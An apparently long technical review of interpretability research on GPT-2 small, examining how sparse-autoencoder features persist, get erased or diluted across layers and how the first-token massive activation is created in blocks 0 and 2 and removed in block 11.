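Suppose the embedding of "panic" contributes one unit along some direction, and block 0 adds four units along a perpendicular direction whenever it receives this token. The two parts always occur together, so the layer-1 SAE learns a single feature for the combined vector (1, 4). Its cosine with the original direction (1, 0) is 1/√17, or 0.24. The direction count would include the original feature among those that vanished, even though the layer-0 and layer-1 features fire on exactly the same tokens and the original unit remains unchanged in the stream.

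Cho and colleagues don't report the cosine for the "panic" pair, which could be among the 13 per cent that match. They found that single-word features keep their directions across layers better than other features do. Still, the example fits their explanation of the break, which is that layer 0 encodes which token is present, before any attention layer has brought in information from other tokens. That layer contains 91 per cent of the single-word features they identified in GPT-2 small. So the 86.8 per cent measures how many feature directions block 0 changes, not how much information it discards.

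The researchers confirmed the break with a comparison that doesn't match individual features. They measured how well the 50 main directions of variation among one SAE's decoder vectors line up with those of the next SAE, on a scale from 0 (the two sets are perpendicular) to 1 (they span the same space). The alignment was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, about 0.95 for each transition from layer 1 to layer 5, and 0.92 on average after that.

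This overall alignment is, however, a poor guide to whether individual features have a match. In later layers of GPT-2 small it stays above 0.9, although 30 to 40 per cent of features lack a match. Gemma-2-2B has a similar break after layer 0 (82.8 per cent unmatched). In its later layers, fewer than 5 per cent of features lack a match, but the average alignment from layer 5 on is only 0.51.

### Using one dictionary at several layers

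If directions and activations changed little from layer to layer, an SAE trained at one layer should also work at neighbouring layers. Dorrell (2026) tested this in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, using the layer-8 SAE on about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText. The table gives the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained at each layer. A value of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average vector.

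| Layer | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.38 |

The unexplained share roughly doubles one layer away and more than triples two layers earlier. Two layers later, the SAE does worse than no SAE.

Several changes besides rotating directions contribute to these numbers. Dorrell applied the SAE without adjustment, and the stream grows from layer to layer, so the SAE's offsets and thresholds no longer suit the vectors it receives. The average vector may also shift. Feature 5402 fires on 1 to 3 per cent of tokens at layer 8 but on 84 to 99 per cent at layer 10, at every position in the text. Something common to nearly all tokens, rather than a particular property of the text, must be pushing it over its threshold. Feature 16021 shows a similar effect at an earlier layer. Among the first 40 tokens of a text, it fires on 6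 to 38 per cent at layer 8 and on all of them at layer 6.

The jump in error from 0.25 at layer 9 to 1.38 at layer 10 may also come from a large change along a few directions. In an analysis of the main directions of the error, Dorrell found residuals with a standard deviation of 66 at layer 10, compared with about 3 at layer 8. Such a change could produce most of the error while leaving most features unchanged, which would also fit the high alignment that Cho and colleagues measured in the later layers.

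A fairer test is to train a single SAE on all layers from the start. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treating the stream vector after each block as a separate training example. They first standardised the vectors, which removes the average and the differences in scale. They worked mainly with five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and trained further SAEs on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to see whether the results carried over. The SAE for GPT-2 small has 49,152 features and keeps only the 32 most active for each vector.

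Since components leave the stream alone unless they write to it, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To check, they described each feature's activity on a token as a distribution over layers:

share of layer L = activation at layer L / sum of the activations at all layers

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at a single layer, and it grows as the activity spreads over more distant layers. For example, if a feature fires only at layer 3 on one token and, equally strongly, only at layer 9 on another, its variance is 0 on each token but 9 when the two are pooled.

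The results looked much like this example. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance for a single feature was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance over all features, so most features are not tied to one layer. On a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of that feature's pooled variance. So the same feature may fire at an early layer in one text and at a late layer in another, but it often fires at only one layer in each text. Plots for GPT-2 small showed the same pattern as those for Pythia.

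A gradual change of directions could cause this, because a feature would drift out of range of its own encoder vector after a layer or two. Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with the tuned lens, which uses a linear map for each layer to convert its stream vectors into the form used at the final layer. Activity on single prompts became somewhat more spread out, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They also compared the decoder vectors within each Pythia SAE and found few pairs with very similar directions. There should have been many if the SAEs had needed a slightly rotated copy of each feature for every layer. Neither check rules out large, abrupt changes like the invented one for "panic". The tuned lens is also trained to preserve only what matters for predicting the next token.

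The limit of 32 active features may also explain why a feature vanishes. If a feature keeps its strength while later blocks add larger vectors, standardising shrinks it relative to the rest. It then drops out of the top 32 and its activation falls to zero. Nothing has cancelled the feature, and a component that reads along its direction could still pick it up, though more faintly. Bloom's SAEs, which have no such limit, use about 54 to 71 features per token in layers 7 to 11.

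The shared dictionary also reconstructs GPT-2 small's residual stream imperfectly. When Lawson and colleagues replaced the stream with its reconstruction, the cross-entropy loss rose by 0.76, which roughly halves the geometric mean probability of the correct token. With Bloom's separate SAEs the rise was at most about 0.27, although the texts were different. Lawson and colleagues' SAE may therefore miss some of the persistence they expected.

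### Active features by depth

Turnover counts can't show whether the model accumulates information. Every one of Bloom's SAEs has 24,576 features, so if matches are one to one, as many features must appear at each step as disappear. The number of features that fire on an average token is free to change, and Bloom measured it for every layer:

| Layer | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 |
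| 1 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 25.8 |
| 4 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 43.6 |
| 6 | 49.7 |
| 7 | 57.3 |
| 8 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 53.8 |
| 11 | 59.2 |

The summary at the top of Bloom's post gives 5 for the first layer, but the post's table gives 12.2. The count rises nearly sixfold up to layer 9, then falls by about a quarter across block 9 and recovers slightly across block 10.

This looks like build-up followed by discard, which matches the suggestion by Balcells and colleagues that the model builds features for later use and then drops them. But the SAEs themselves might produce the curve. Bloom relays a warning from Georg Lang that when residual stream vectors get longer, the squared reconstruction error grows with the square of their length, while the penalty on activations grows only in proportion to it. All twelve SAEs used the same penalty coefficient, so training would have pushed less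 hard for sparsity in the later layers, where the vectors are longer, and more features would fire there even if the stream held no more information.

Dorrell describes the training loss differently, and the difference matters. In that account, the code divided the squared error by the length of the centred stream vector:

loss = |ε|² / (768 × |x − x̄|) + c × (sum of the activations)

In this formula, x̄ is the average stream vector, not a reconstruction. If the stream vector, error and activations all double in size, both terms double, so their balance stays the same. A numerical check at layer 8 also supports Dorrell's account. At an optimum, the training loss determines how much error should remain along an active feature's direction. The formula predicts a median of 2.32, and Dorrell measured 2.38. Without the division, the prediction would be about 0.03. If the other SAEs used the same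 loss, as Dorrell states, Lang's explanation for the rise is wrong.

That makes a real increase more plausible, but a count of active features still doesn't measure information, because an SAE may need several features for something that the model represents in one piece. The share of features that ever fire also rises, from 80 per cent at layer 0 to nearly 100 per cent at layer 5. This suggests that the stream before block 0, which represents only tokens and positions, needs a smaller dictionary. From layer 6 on, every feature is in use, so this measure can't rise any further.

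The fall at layer 10 is harder to interpret. Weaker pressure for sparsity can't explain it, because that would have raised the count. But the layer-10 SAE explains slightly less of the variance than the layer-9 SAE (91.1 against 92.1 per cent), and putting its reconstruction back into the model gives a higher loss (3.52 against 3.45), so it may have missed some features. At layer 11 the explained variance recovers to 93.3 per cent with 59 active features, still 12 fewer than at layer 9. This suggests that some of the fall is real, although the loss at layer 11 is the highest of any layer, at 3.57.

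Net changes in the feature count also don't show how many features each block adds and removes. The average count rises from 43.6 to 49.7 between layers 5 and 6, but block 5 might have added about six features to each token and removed none, or added 30 and removed 24. Distinguishing these cases would require matching the features active on each token with those active on the same token one layer later, and separating features that a block cancelled from those that split, merged or fell below a threshold.

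*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) examines whether inference in language models runs through distinct stages, as some researchers have proposed. The measurements on GPT-2 small suggest two possible boundaries between stages. In block 0, most feature directions change, as they do in Gemma-2-2B. Across block 9, the number of active features falls, and the layer-8 SAE, which still works adequately on layer 9, fails completely. Between these blocks the changes look gradual, with the number of active features rising by roughly 4 to 10 per layer and the main directions staying closely aligned.

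The evidence for a boundary at block 0 is much stronger than the evidence for one at block 9, because the matching of single features and the alignment of the main directions both show the boundary at block 0. At block 9, the alignment shows no comparable break, and a shift along a few directions could explain why the layer-8 SAE fails. Lawson and colleagues expect the stream after the final block to differ sharply from everything before it, because it represents only the prediction of the next token. Bloom's SAEs stop before that point, so they can't show whether GPT-2 small has a third boundary there.

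## Which components remove what earlier layers wrote?

An SAE feature can stop firing, or have no match in the next layer, for several reasons. Only one of them is erasure, where a component cancels what an earlier one wrote. Showing erasure requires identifying the component that wrote the feature, the component that cancels it, and the link between them.

### A test for erasure

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* defines erasure in three steps. One component writes a vector to the stream, later components read the vector and use it, and an erasing component then reads it and writes a negative version. To track how much of the vector is left, the researchers use the projection ratio. If b is the output of the writing component and a is the stream at some later point, then

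projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if all of b is present in the stream and 0 if none of it is. Here is an invented example with a stream of two numbers, in which the writer's output b is (3, 4), so |b|² is 25:

| Step | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Projection ratio of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (4, −3) | 0 |
| The writer adds b | (3, 4) | (7, 1) | 1 |
| A later head writes | (−2, −4) | (5, −3) | 0.12 |

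One can also compute the ratio for the later head's output alone, which gives −22/25, or −0.88. The ratios of separate components add up to the ratio of their sum, so a fall in the stream's ratio splits exactly among the components that caused it. (One sentence in the paper swaps a and b when it turns to erasing components, but the ratios add up only in the order given here.)

A later head can have a negative ratio without responding to the writer. It may add (−2, −4) on every text, or its output may happen to overlap with b. We can test this by subtracting b from only the later head's input. If the head is erasing b, its negative write should disappear.

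### Six heads that cancel an earlier one

The researchers applied this test to GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four blocks and a stream of 512 numbers. They measured the projection ratio for every head and MLP on 300 random samples of the model's training data. The most striking result was for head 0.2, whose output stayed almost fully present until the end of block 1. Its ratio then fell to 0.12 across the attention layer of block 2.

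Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently write in the opposite direction to head 0.2. Their summed output has a median ratio of −0.907, so they typically cancel about 91 per cent of what head 0.2 wrote. The quartiles are −0.700 and −1.128, so in at least a quarter of cases the six heads subtract more than head 0.2 wrote.

For the causal check, the researchers removed head 0.2's output from the vectors that the six heads copy and transform, but left the heads' attention weights unchanged. The stream's ratio after that attention layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the six heads' median ratios were close to zero. The researchers estimate that about 85 per cent of the erasure in block 2 depends on this direct route. In the altered run, the ratio fell again after block 2, so later components seem to contribute to the erasure too.

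This is good evidence for the first and last steps of the definition. The researchers did not test the middle step, so we don't know whether any component used head 0.2's output before block 2 cancelled it.

### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores each component separately, so head 0.2's score includes an effect on the logits that the six heads largely cancel. The sum over all components is still correct, but head 0.2's score is misleading by itself.

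To measure this problem, the researchers took 30 random texts and computed the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at each position. They compared head 0.2's contribution to this difference with the part of the six heads' contribution that comes from reading head 0.2's output. The correlation was −0.70, and the slope of the fitted line was −0.61, so on average the six heads cancel about 61 per cent of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

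They then looked for tokens whose columns in the output matrix align with head 0.2's output, and wrote prompts that those tokens would naturally complete. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Direct logit attribution assigns a substantial share of this difference to head 0.2, as though the head had helped compute the answer.

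But the share hardly changed when the researchers fed head 0.2 inputs from 300 unrelated texts, so the head favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. The same swap severely affected the other heads that the method had credited most. Prompts that call for "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code gave the same results.

The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching. Their measurements also suggest a simple correction, which is to take the part of the six heads' share that comes from reading head 0.2's output, add it to head 0.2's own share, and report the net effect.

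The prompts also raise the question of whether the six heads remove any information about the text. If head 0.2 has the same effect on the logits in every text, much of its output may be a constant vector that carries no such information. Suppose a head writes (10, 1) for French text and (10, −1) for English, and a later head adds (−10, 0) to both. The second number still shows the language as clearly as before, even though the projection ratio falls from 1 to 0.01, which suggests almost complete erasure. Subtracting each component's average output before calculating the ratio would prevent this mistake.

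The result also concerns only one head in one small model, as the researchers point out. They did not test GPT-2 small, but the same measurement would be easy to run on its 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

### MLP neurons that write against what they read

A single MLP neuron can also erase what earlier layers wrote if its output weights point in the opposite direction to its input weights. Elhage and colleagues noticed such neurons in 2021, and several later studies looked for them more systematically.

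The study closest to GPT-2 small is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), in which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used copies of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that another group had trained from new random starting points. They found that neurons active on a very large share of tokens almost always have nearly opposite input and output weights. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, or blocks 0 to 2 in a 12-block model. Gurnee and colleagues listed this among several results they didn't fully understand.

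The cosine between input and output weights was rarely below about −0.8. At that value, a neuron that subtracts 8 units along the direction it reads also writes 6 units in a perpendicular direction. Even the most extreme of these neurons therefore also adds something new to the residual stream.

A neuron that is always strongly active subtracts roughly the same fraction of the direction in every text, because GPT-2's activation function is almost linear for large positive inputs. Such a neuron could keep a direction small in general, but it can't delete a feature only in texts where the model no longer needs it. No neurons in the other copies had closely matching firing patterns, so one can't look up the same neurons in OpenAI's original model.

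Kearney had already described neurons of this kind in his 2023 MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*. He compared the output weights of every MLP neuron with the input weights of all MLP neurons. The best matches were mostly within the same layer, and often within the same neuron, although he had expected them in the next few layers. He called a neuron an "erase" neuron if its input and output weights were opposed and a "preserve" neuron if they were aligned.

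In the thesis, Kearney names the models as GPT-2 medium and the larger GPT-J. But GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and the GPT-2 results tables list only 12. Kearney may have used GPT-2 small by mistake, or reported only half of the layers.

Kearney also examined a few erase neurons from layer 1 on ordinary English text. Adding one neuron's output to the stream moved the values along that neuron's input direction closer to zero and reduced their spread. Removing the neuron made the MLP's total output along that direction correlate much more strongly with the input. Kearney concluded that a single neuron did a substantial part of the erasing.

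If "total output" means only what the MLP adds to the stream, the erase neuron may instead have mainly offset other neurons that were strengthening the feature, while removing little of what earlier blocks wrote. An MLP that shrinks a feature has to write a larger negative amount when the feature is stronger, so its output should correlate negatively with its input. Kearney describes the correlation as weak when the neuron is included and strong when it is not, apparently meaning positive in both cases.

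Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, started instead from what makes a neuron fire. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and looked for neurons in the first half of each model that respond to one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. Those tokens had to account for at least 95 per cent of the neuron's activations, and each token had to trigger the neuron at least 95 per cent of the times it appeared. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons.

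The output vectors of over 80 per cent of these neurons point away from the tokens that trigger them. For example, a neuron in layer 5 of the largest model detects "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as the next token, and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the identity of the current token, whereas the usual view had been that later additions only obscure it.

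About half of the neurons would point away from their tokens even if the directions were unrelated, which makes the 80 per cent less striking. Voita and colleagues also measured direction using the output matrix, so a negative value shows that the neuron makes "weather" less likely as the next word. That could just prevent the model from repeating itself. The neuron removes the current token's identity only to the extent that the stream represents that identity along the same direction. In GPT-2 small the embeddings and the output matrix are the same, so a token's embedding and output directions coincide at first, but block 0 changes many feature directions.

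Newer models seem to have their erasing neurons elsewhere. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Neurons in these models have a second set of input weights, called the gate:

neuron output = g(w(gate) · z) × (w(in) · z) × w(out)

where z is the normalised stream and g is a smooth function that is close to zero for large negative inputs. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w(in) and w(out) is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. The "depletion" neurons, which write against what they read, are mostly in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze point out that this contrasts with GPT-2 and OPT, where similar neurons appear early, so results from current models can't tell us where GPT-2 small does its erasing.

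The paper classifies neurons by their weights alone, without ablations, so a neuron's classification may not match its effect on a given input. For example, neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B depletes the prediction "again" according to its weights. But when "again" is only weakly present, as after the word "once", the gate input is slightly negative and the activation function g returns a small negative number. This flips the sign of the neuron's output, so the neuron strengthens "again" instead.

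GPT-2 medium does have something comparable in its last layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found a sharp increase in suppression neurons. These neurons lower the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years. The ones that suppress years fire much more often when the next token is a year, so they probably moderate a prediction that other neurons have already written. The study did not show that suppression neurons read the direction they write against. GPT-2 small has attention heads that similarly act against earlier predictions, including some in the indirect-object circuit discussed below.

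### Erasure and dilution

A feature can lose influence even if no component writes against it. In the first example above, suppose the component right after the writer adds (8, −6). This vector is perpendicular to b, so the projection ratio stays at 1, but the stream's length grows from 7.1 to 15.8. Every component reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the next one receives b at only 45 per cent of its former strength.

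This kind of dilution happens throughout the model. In GPT-2 XL, the stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer on average. After n layers, an untouched feature therefore reaches the next component at 1/1.045ⁿ of its original strength:

| Layers since the feature was written | Strength after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80 per cent |
| 12 | 59 per cent |
| 24 | 35 per cent |
| 48 | 12 per cent |

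GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, so its embeddings contribute little by the end unless later blocks reinforce them. GPT-2 small has 12, and its growth rate may be different. If the rate is the same, a feature from its embeddings would still have 59 per cent of its original strength at the output matrix. That drop could put the feature below a component's threshold. For example, after 11 layers, a feature that started at a strength of 0.8 would be too weak to activate a neuron with a threshold of 0.5.

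Normalisation may be why the stream grows, because it makes cancelling an old feature harder than writing new features slightly larger than the old ones. To cancel a feature of strength s, a component has to write −s, but it reads s/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the stream. If the component multiplies what it reads by −2, it cancels the feature exactly only when σ is 2. It removes 80 per cent when σ is 2.5 and 125 per cent when σ is 1.6. The uneven erasure in GELU-4L looks much like this, although varying attention weights could also explain it.

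Dilution weakens all old features alike, so the model has to write any that it still needs again. Kearney's preserve neurons could do this, though he proposed that they protect features from interference by other writes.

Comparing the projection ratio with the same ratio divided by σ distinguishes dilution from erasure. If only the divided ratio falls, the feature has been diluted. Anyone who studies only normalised vectors will see a decline under both dilution and erasure, and may look for an erasing component that doesn't exist.

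### What probes show

All the tests so far follow a known vector. Probes instead test whether a property is still readable in any direction. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token or a nearby one. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars".

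Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole expression. The evidence is against the alternative explanation that the probes failed because they had seen too few names in training. Probe accuracy did not drop as sharply at the first and middle tokens of the same names, and the names were about as rare in the training data as the other sequences in the test.

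The information might still have moved to directions that the model uses only at the last token of a word or name. Each probe learned one set of directions from all kinds of tokens, so it would miss such a move. A probe trained only on those last tokens could detect it.

The drop is also an unreliable way to identify individual expressions that a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues searched 500 Wikipedia articles for such expressions, using a score based on how much the probes' confidence in the correct tokens falls between layers 1 and 9. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9 per cent of the roughly 1,800 sequences they found were multi-token words or names, but the search found only about 1.6 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. In Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of the sequences found were multi-token words or names.

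The study did not include GPT-2, but the tables in Kearney's thesis include some relevant measurements from the 12 layers. Among other properties, he tested whether a token repeats an earlier one. At each layer, he chose the MLP neuron whose input weights best separated repeated tokens from new ones, then measured its accuracy on fresh examples, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Point in the stream | Accuracy |
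|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.50 |
| After attention in block 0 | 0.69 |
| After attention in block 1 | 0.94 |
| After attention in block 4 | 0.85 |
| After attention in block 5 | 0.94 |
| After attention in block 8 | 0.76 |
| After attention in block 11 | 0.63 |

Kearney tried only the directions that each layer's own MLP reads, one at a time. Measured this way, the property seems to build up in the first two blocks and fade in the second half of the network. The fall to 0.63 shows that no neuron in the last MLP detects repeated tokens well, but the information could still be in the residual stream.

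The dip at block 4 shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. Block 5's attention may write the property again, since its output alone gives an accuracy of 0.88. Or the property may still have been present at block 4, and block 5's MLP has a neuron that reads it better.

A mathematical result also gives a reason not to equate a failed probe with lost information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a transformer never produces the same sequence of hidden states for two different texts. Its tests found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, and its algorithm recovers the exact input text from the hidden states. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof.

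The result for the final hidden states also holds at every earlier layer. Each layer's states depend only on the previous layer's, so two texts with identical states at layer 5 would also have identical final states.

The theorem guarantees less about a single position. In GPT-2, a token can't affect the vectors before it. If two texts are the same up to "Star" and then continue with "Wars" and "Trek", all their vectors up to "Star" are identical, so the vectors at the next position must differ. The vector at "Wars" therefore always identifies "Wars" given the preceding text, even if a linear probe can't read the token from it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this vector also identifies "Star", because the vector at "Star" is enough to distinguish texts that differ there.

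The proof also requires only that the vectors differ. A difference in the sixth decimal place is enough, but it is probably too small for any later component to use.

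## Where is GPT-2 small's largest signal written and removed?

At the first token of a text, a few of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream become very large. The largest, dimension 447, reaches about 3,000 in the middle of the model, while values at later tokens are typically about a hundred times smaller. The signal is a good test case because it is so large that no SAE or probe is needed to see where it enters and leaves the stream.

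Sun, Chen and colleagues call such values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They loosely define them as values whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In some models they also found massive activations at full stops, line breaks or words such as "and", but in GPT-2 only at the first token.

### A default target for attention

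The signal can carry almost no information about the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so its stream vector at every layer is the same in all texts that begin with that token.

Later tokens nevertheless attend heavily to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Because attention weights sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to something. The first token is a fairly harmless choice because, in the middle blocks, a head would copy a much smaller vector from it than from other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 models that control how much a head attends to the first token. These neurons also change the size of the head's output, in effect turning the head on or off.

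Layer normalisation helps to give the attention heads nearly the same vector at the first position, whatever token is there. If one coordinate is 3,000 and the others are negligible, the standard deviation σ is about 3,000/√768, or 108. Dividing by σ reduces the large coordinate to 27.7 and a coordinate of 5 to 0.05.

Sun and colleagues tested whether models need these values by setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, this raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average instead left perplexity at 4.88, so the model needs the values, but they can be constant, like a bias term.

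They didn't repeat this test on GPT-2, but trained three small GPT-2 models from scratch. One was standard, one had a learned extra token at the start, and one gave each attention head its own learned vectors to attend to instead of a token. All three performed equally well, but only the last had no massive activations. Three other kinds of built-in bias did not eliminate them. This suggests that GPT-2 develops the signal because its attention heads have nothing else suitable to attend to by default.

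### How the signal appears in SAEs

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which they describe as three quarters of the way through. This layer is the stream after block 8, so their SAEs read the same vectors as the layer-9 SAE in Bloom's set.

They looked at the features that fire most often in several of these SAEs. The third most frequent was always a first-token feature, whose activation at the first token was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. It fires on about 30 per cent of all tokens, but much more weakly on the later ones and in no interpretable pattern. Gao and colleagues suspect that these weak activations are interference from overlapping directions. Recording only whether the feature fires, and not how strongly, would therefore not show that it represents the first token.

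The narrow range shows that the direction is nearly constant, but not that the size is. These SAEs rescale every vector to the same length before encoding it, so the activation would hardly change if the signal were half as large.

The SAEs also reconstruct the first token with a lower relative error than other tokens, but using the reconstruction damages the model's prediction there more. Both can happen because the vector is so long. An error of 1 per cent in a vector of length 3,000 is 30, which could be large compared with whatever the vector holds about the first token itself. Gao and colleagues consider the results consistent with the large signal mainly serving attention from later tokens.

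### Block 0 starts the signal

In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) trace the signal to the first position embedding. They used 100 texts each of ordinary language, mathematics problems and computer code, all cut to 40 tokens.

A head decides how much token t attends to token s by computing a score. Let z be the normalised stream, Q and K two of the head's matrices, and b and c their learned biases. Apart from a constant scale, the score is

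score(t, s) = (Q z(t) + b) · (K z(s) + c)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, b · K z(s), depends on s but not on t, so it changes every later token's attention score for s by the same amount. In blocks 3 to 10, this term is much larger for the first token than for the others.

To explain why, Ran-Milo and colleagues passed each position embedding p through block 0's MLP by itself and added the result to p:

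position signal = p + MLP(p)

For the first position, coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of this vector are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, and the query bias b gives them unusually large weight through K. At later positions, the position signal tends to produce keys that point away from b.

This position signal is an approximation, because the real MLP also receives the token embedding and the attention output, and its input is normalised. The measured contribution of the first position embedding to the whole block's output had a median cosine of 0.76 with the position signal. At that cosine, the part of the contribution perpendicular to the signal is about 65 per cent as long as the whole vector, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the geometry.

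The measure was the average attention from tokens 21 to 40 to the first token, over all heads in blocks 3 to 10. If every head spread its attention evenly, the result would be 0.034.

| Intervention | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
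| Swap the first two position signals in block 0's MLP output | 0.035 |
| Swap the first two raw position embeddings in block 0's MLP output | 0.557 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Stop keys from using dimensions 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
| Stop keys from using three random dimensions | 0.563 |

The sink depends on position, not on which token comes first. Zeroing the first token's embedding has almost no effect, but replacing its position embedding reduces the attention it receives to less than it would get if attention were spread evenly.

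The two swaps need more care because both change only the output of block 0's MLP. In the first, the researchers replaced the part of the first token's MLP output that lies along its position signal with an equally long part along the second token's position signal, and did the reverse at the second token. Attention to the first token fell almost exactly to the level it would have if attention were spread evenly, and they report that transplanting the signal moves the sink to the new position.

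The second swap did the same with the directions of the raw embeddings and changed very little. This is consistent with the large effect of replacing the raw embedding at the input, because that replacement keeps the first position's embedding from reaching block 0's MLP. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that later blocks rely on the processed signal. However, the control is weaker than it looks, because the swap changes almost nothing if the MLP's output has only a small component along the raw embedding.

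The massive coordinates also account for only some of the attention to the first token, since 65 per cent of it remains when the keys are computed without them. This may be because these coordinates still dominate the normalisation, which leaves the rest of the first token's vector close to zero when the heads read it. Sun and colleagues observed that scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B are often negative. If GPT-2 small is similar, a nearly empty key with a score around zero would still attract more attention than most others.

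### Block 2 amplifies it

The swaps show where the signal starts, but not where it grows. On a short prompt, the MLP of block 2 produces most of the growth in dimension 447. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier work that found this coordinate growing in an early MLP, and they present their result as a more precise account of the same mechanism.

The two findings are consistent. Block 2's MLP applies the same weights at every position, so it can treat the first token differently only if the vector it receives there is already distinctive, and block 0 makes it distinctive. Moving block 0's signal to the second token should therefore make block 2 amplify it there instead. The swap would then have the same effect on attention whether block 0 supplied nearly all of the 3,000 or only a small part.

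The evidence on size favours a small part. Gao and colleagues found that the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions, except in the early layers and after the final one. The evidence up to block 10 looks like this:

| Point in the stream | The first token's vector |
|---|---|
| After block 0 | Dimensions 138, 378 and 447 already stand out in the position signal, but the whole vector is not yet ten times as long as others |
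| After block 2 | The MLP has just supplied most of the growth in dimension 447 |
| Middle blocks, up to block 10 | More than ten times as long as others, with a largest value of about 3,000 |

Splitting the stream by source would therefore show block 2 as the main writer of dimension 447, although block 0 determines which token receives the signal. Neither the source split nor the swap would show both roles on its own.

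After normalisation, the amplification makes the signal only slightly stronger for later heads, but it shrinks the rest of the first token's vector to almost nothing. As an invented example, suppose dimension 447 is 100 after block 0, and the rest of the vector has length 60. After normalisation, the heads read 23.8 along dimension 447 and 14.3 from everything else. If block 2 raises dimension 447 to 3,000, they read 27.7 and 0.6. The larger value also keeps later writes from diluting the signal.

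Skipping all MLPs can't separate the two blocks' effects, because it disables both and disrupts the rest of the model. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped them all because they had observed that later MLPs process position embeddings similarly, though more weakly. That observation seems to conflict with block 2's large contribution, but block 2 normally receives a stream that block 0 has already changed, so its response to a position embedding alone may not reflect its usual behavior. Removing only block 2's MLP output at the first token would measure its role directly.

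Massive activations also come from an early MLP in other models. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them to the intermediate values inside one such MLP. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies the MLP of one early layer as their main source and finds that the normalisation before it regulates their scale. *House of Cards* also reports an exception to the first-token rule in Mistral-7B, where massive activations appear at the first full stop unless the text begins with a special start token.

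### Block 11 removes it

Sun and colleagues plotted the three largest values after each layer for a range of models, including GPT-2 small. They found that massive activations generally stay roughly constant through the middle layers and disappear in the last layer, which is block 11 in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in the lengths of GPT-2 small's stream vectors, and suggested that the model subtracts the signal once its computation must focus on predicting the next token.

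Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran each token in the vocabulary through a GPT-2 model by itself. They name the model as GPT-2 Large but describe 12 blocks, as in GPT-2 small. The average vector was long in the middle layers and much shorter at both ends. They also found that the vectors of tokens other than the first grow sharply in the last block. This growth accounts for part of the fall in the first token's relative length, so the fall in the absolute values is better evidence of removal.

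To return a coordinate near 3,000 to an ordinary size, block 11 must write about −3,000 to it. The removal may be incomplete. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation, they left the first token out of their target for the final stream because that token's variance is consistently higher in GPT-2 models.

The timing of the removal suits the signal's function, because the heads in block 11 read the residual stream before the block changes it, and no attention layer follows. If the signal stayed, the final normalisation would also shrink everything else in the first token's vector, just before the model uses that vector to predict the second token.

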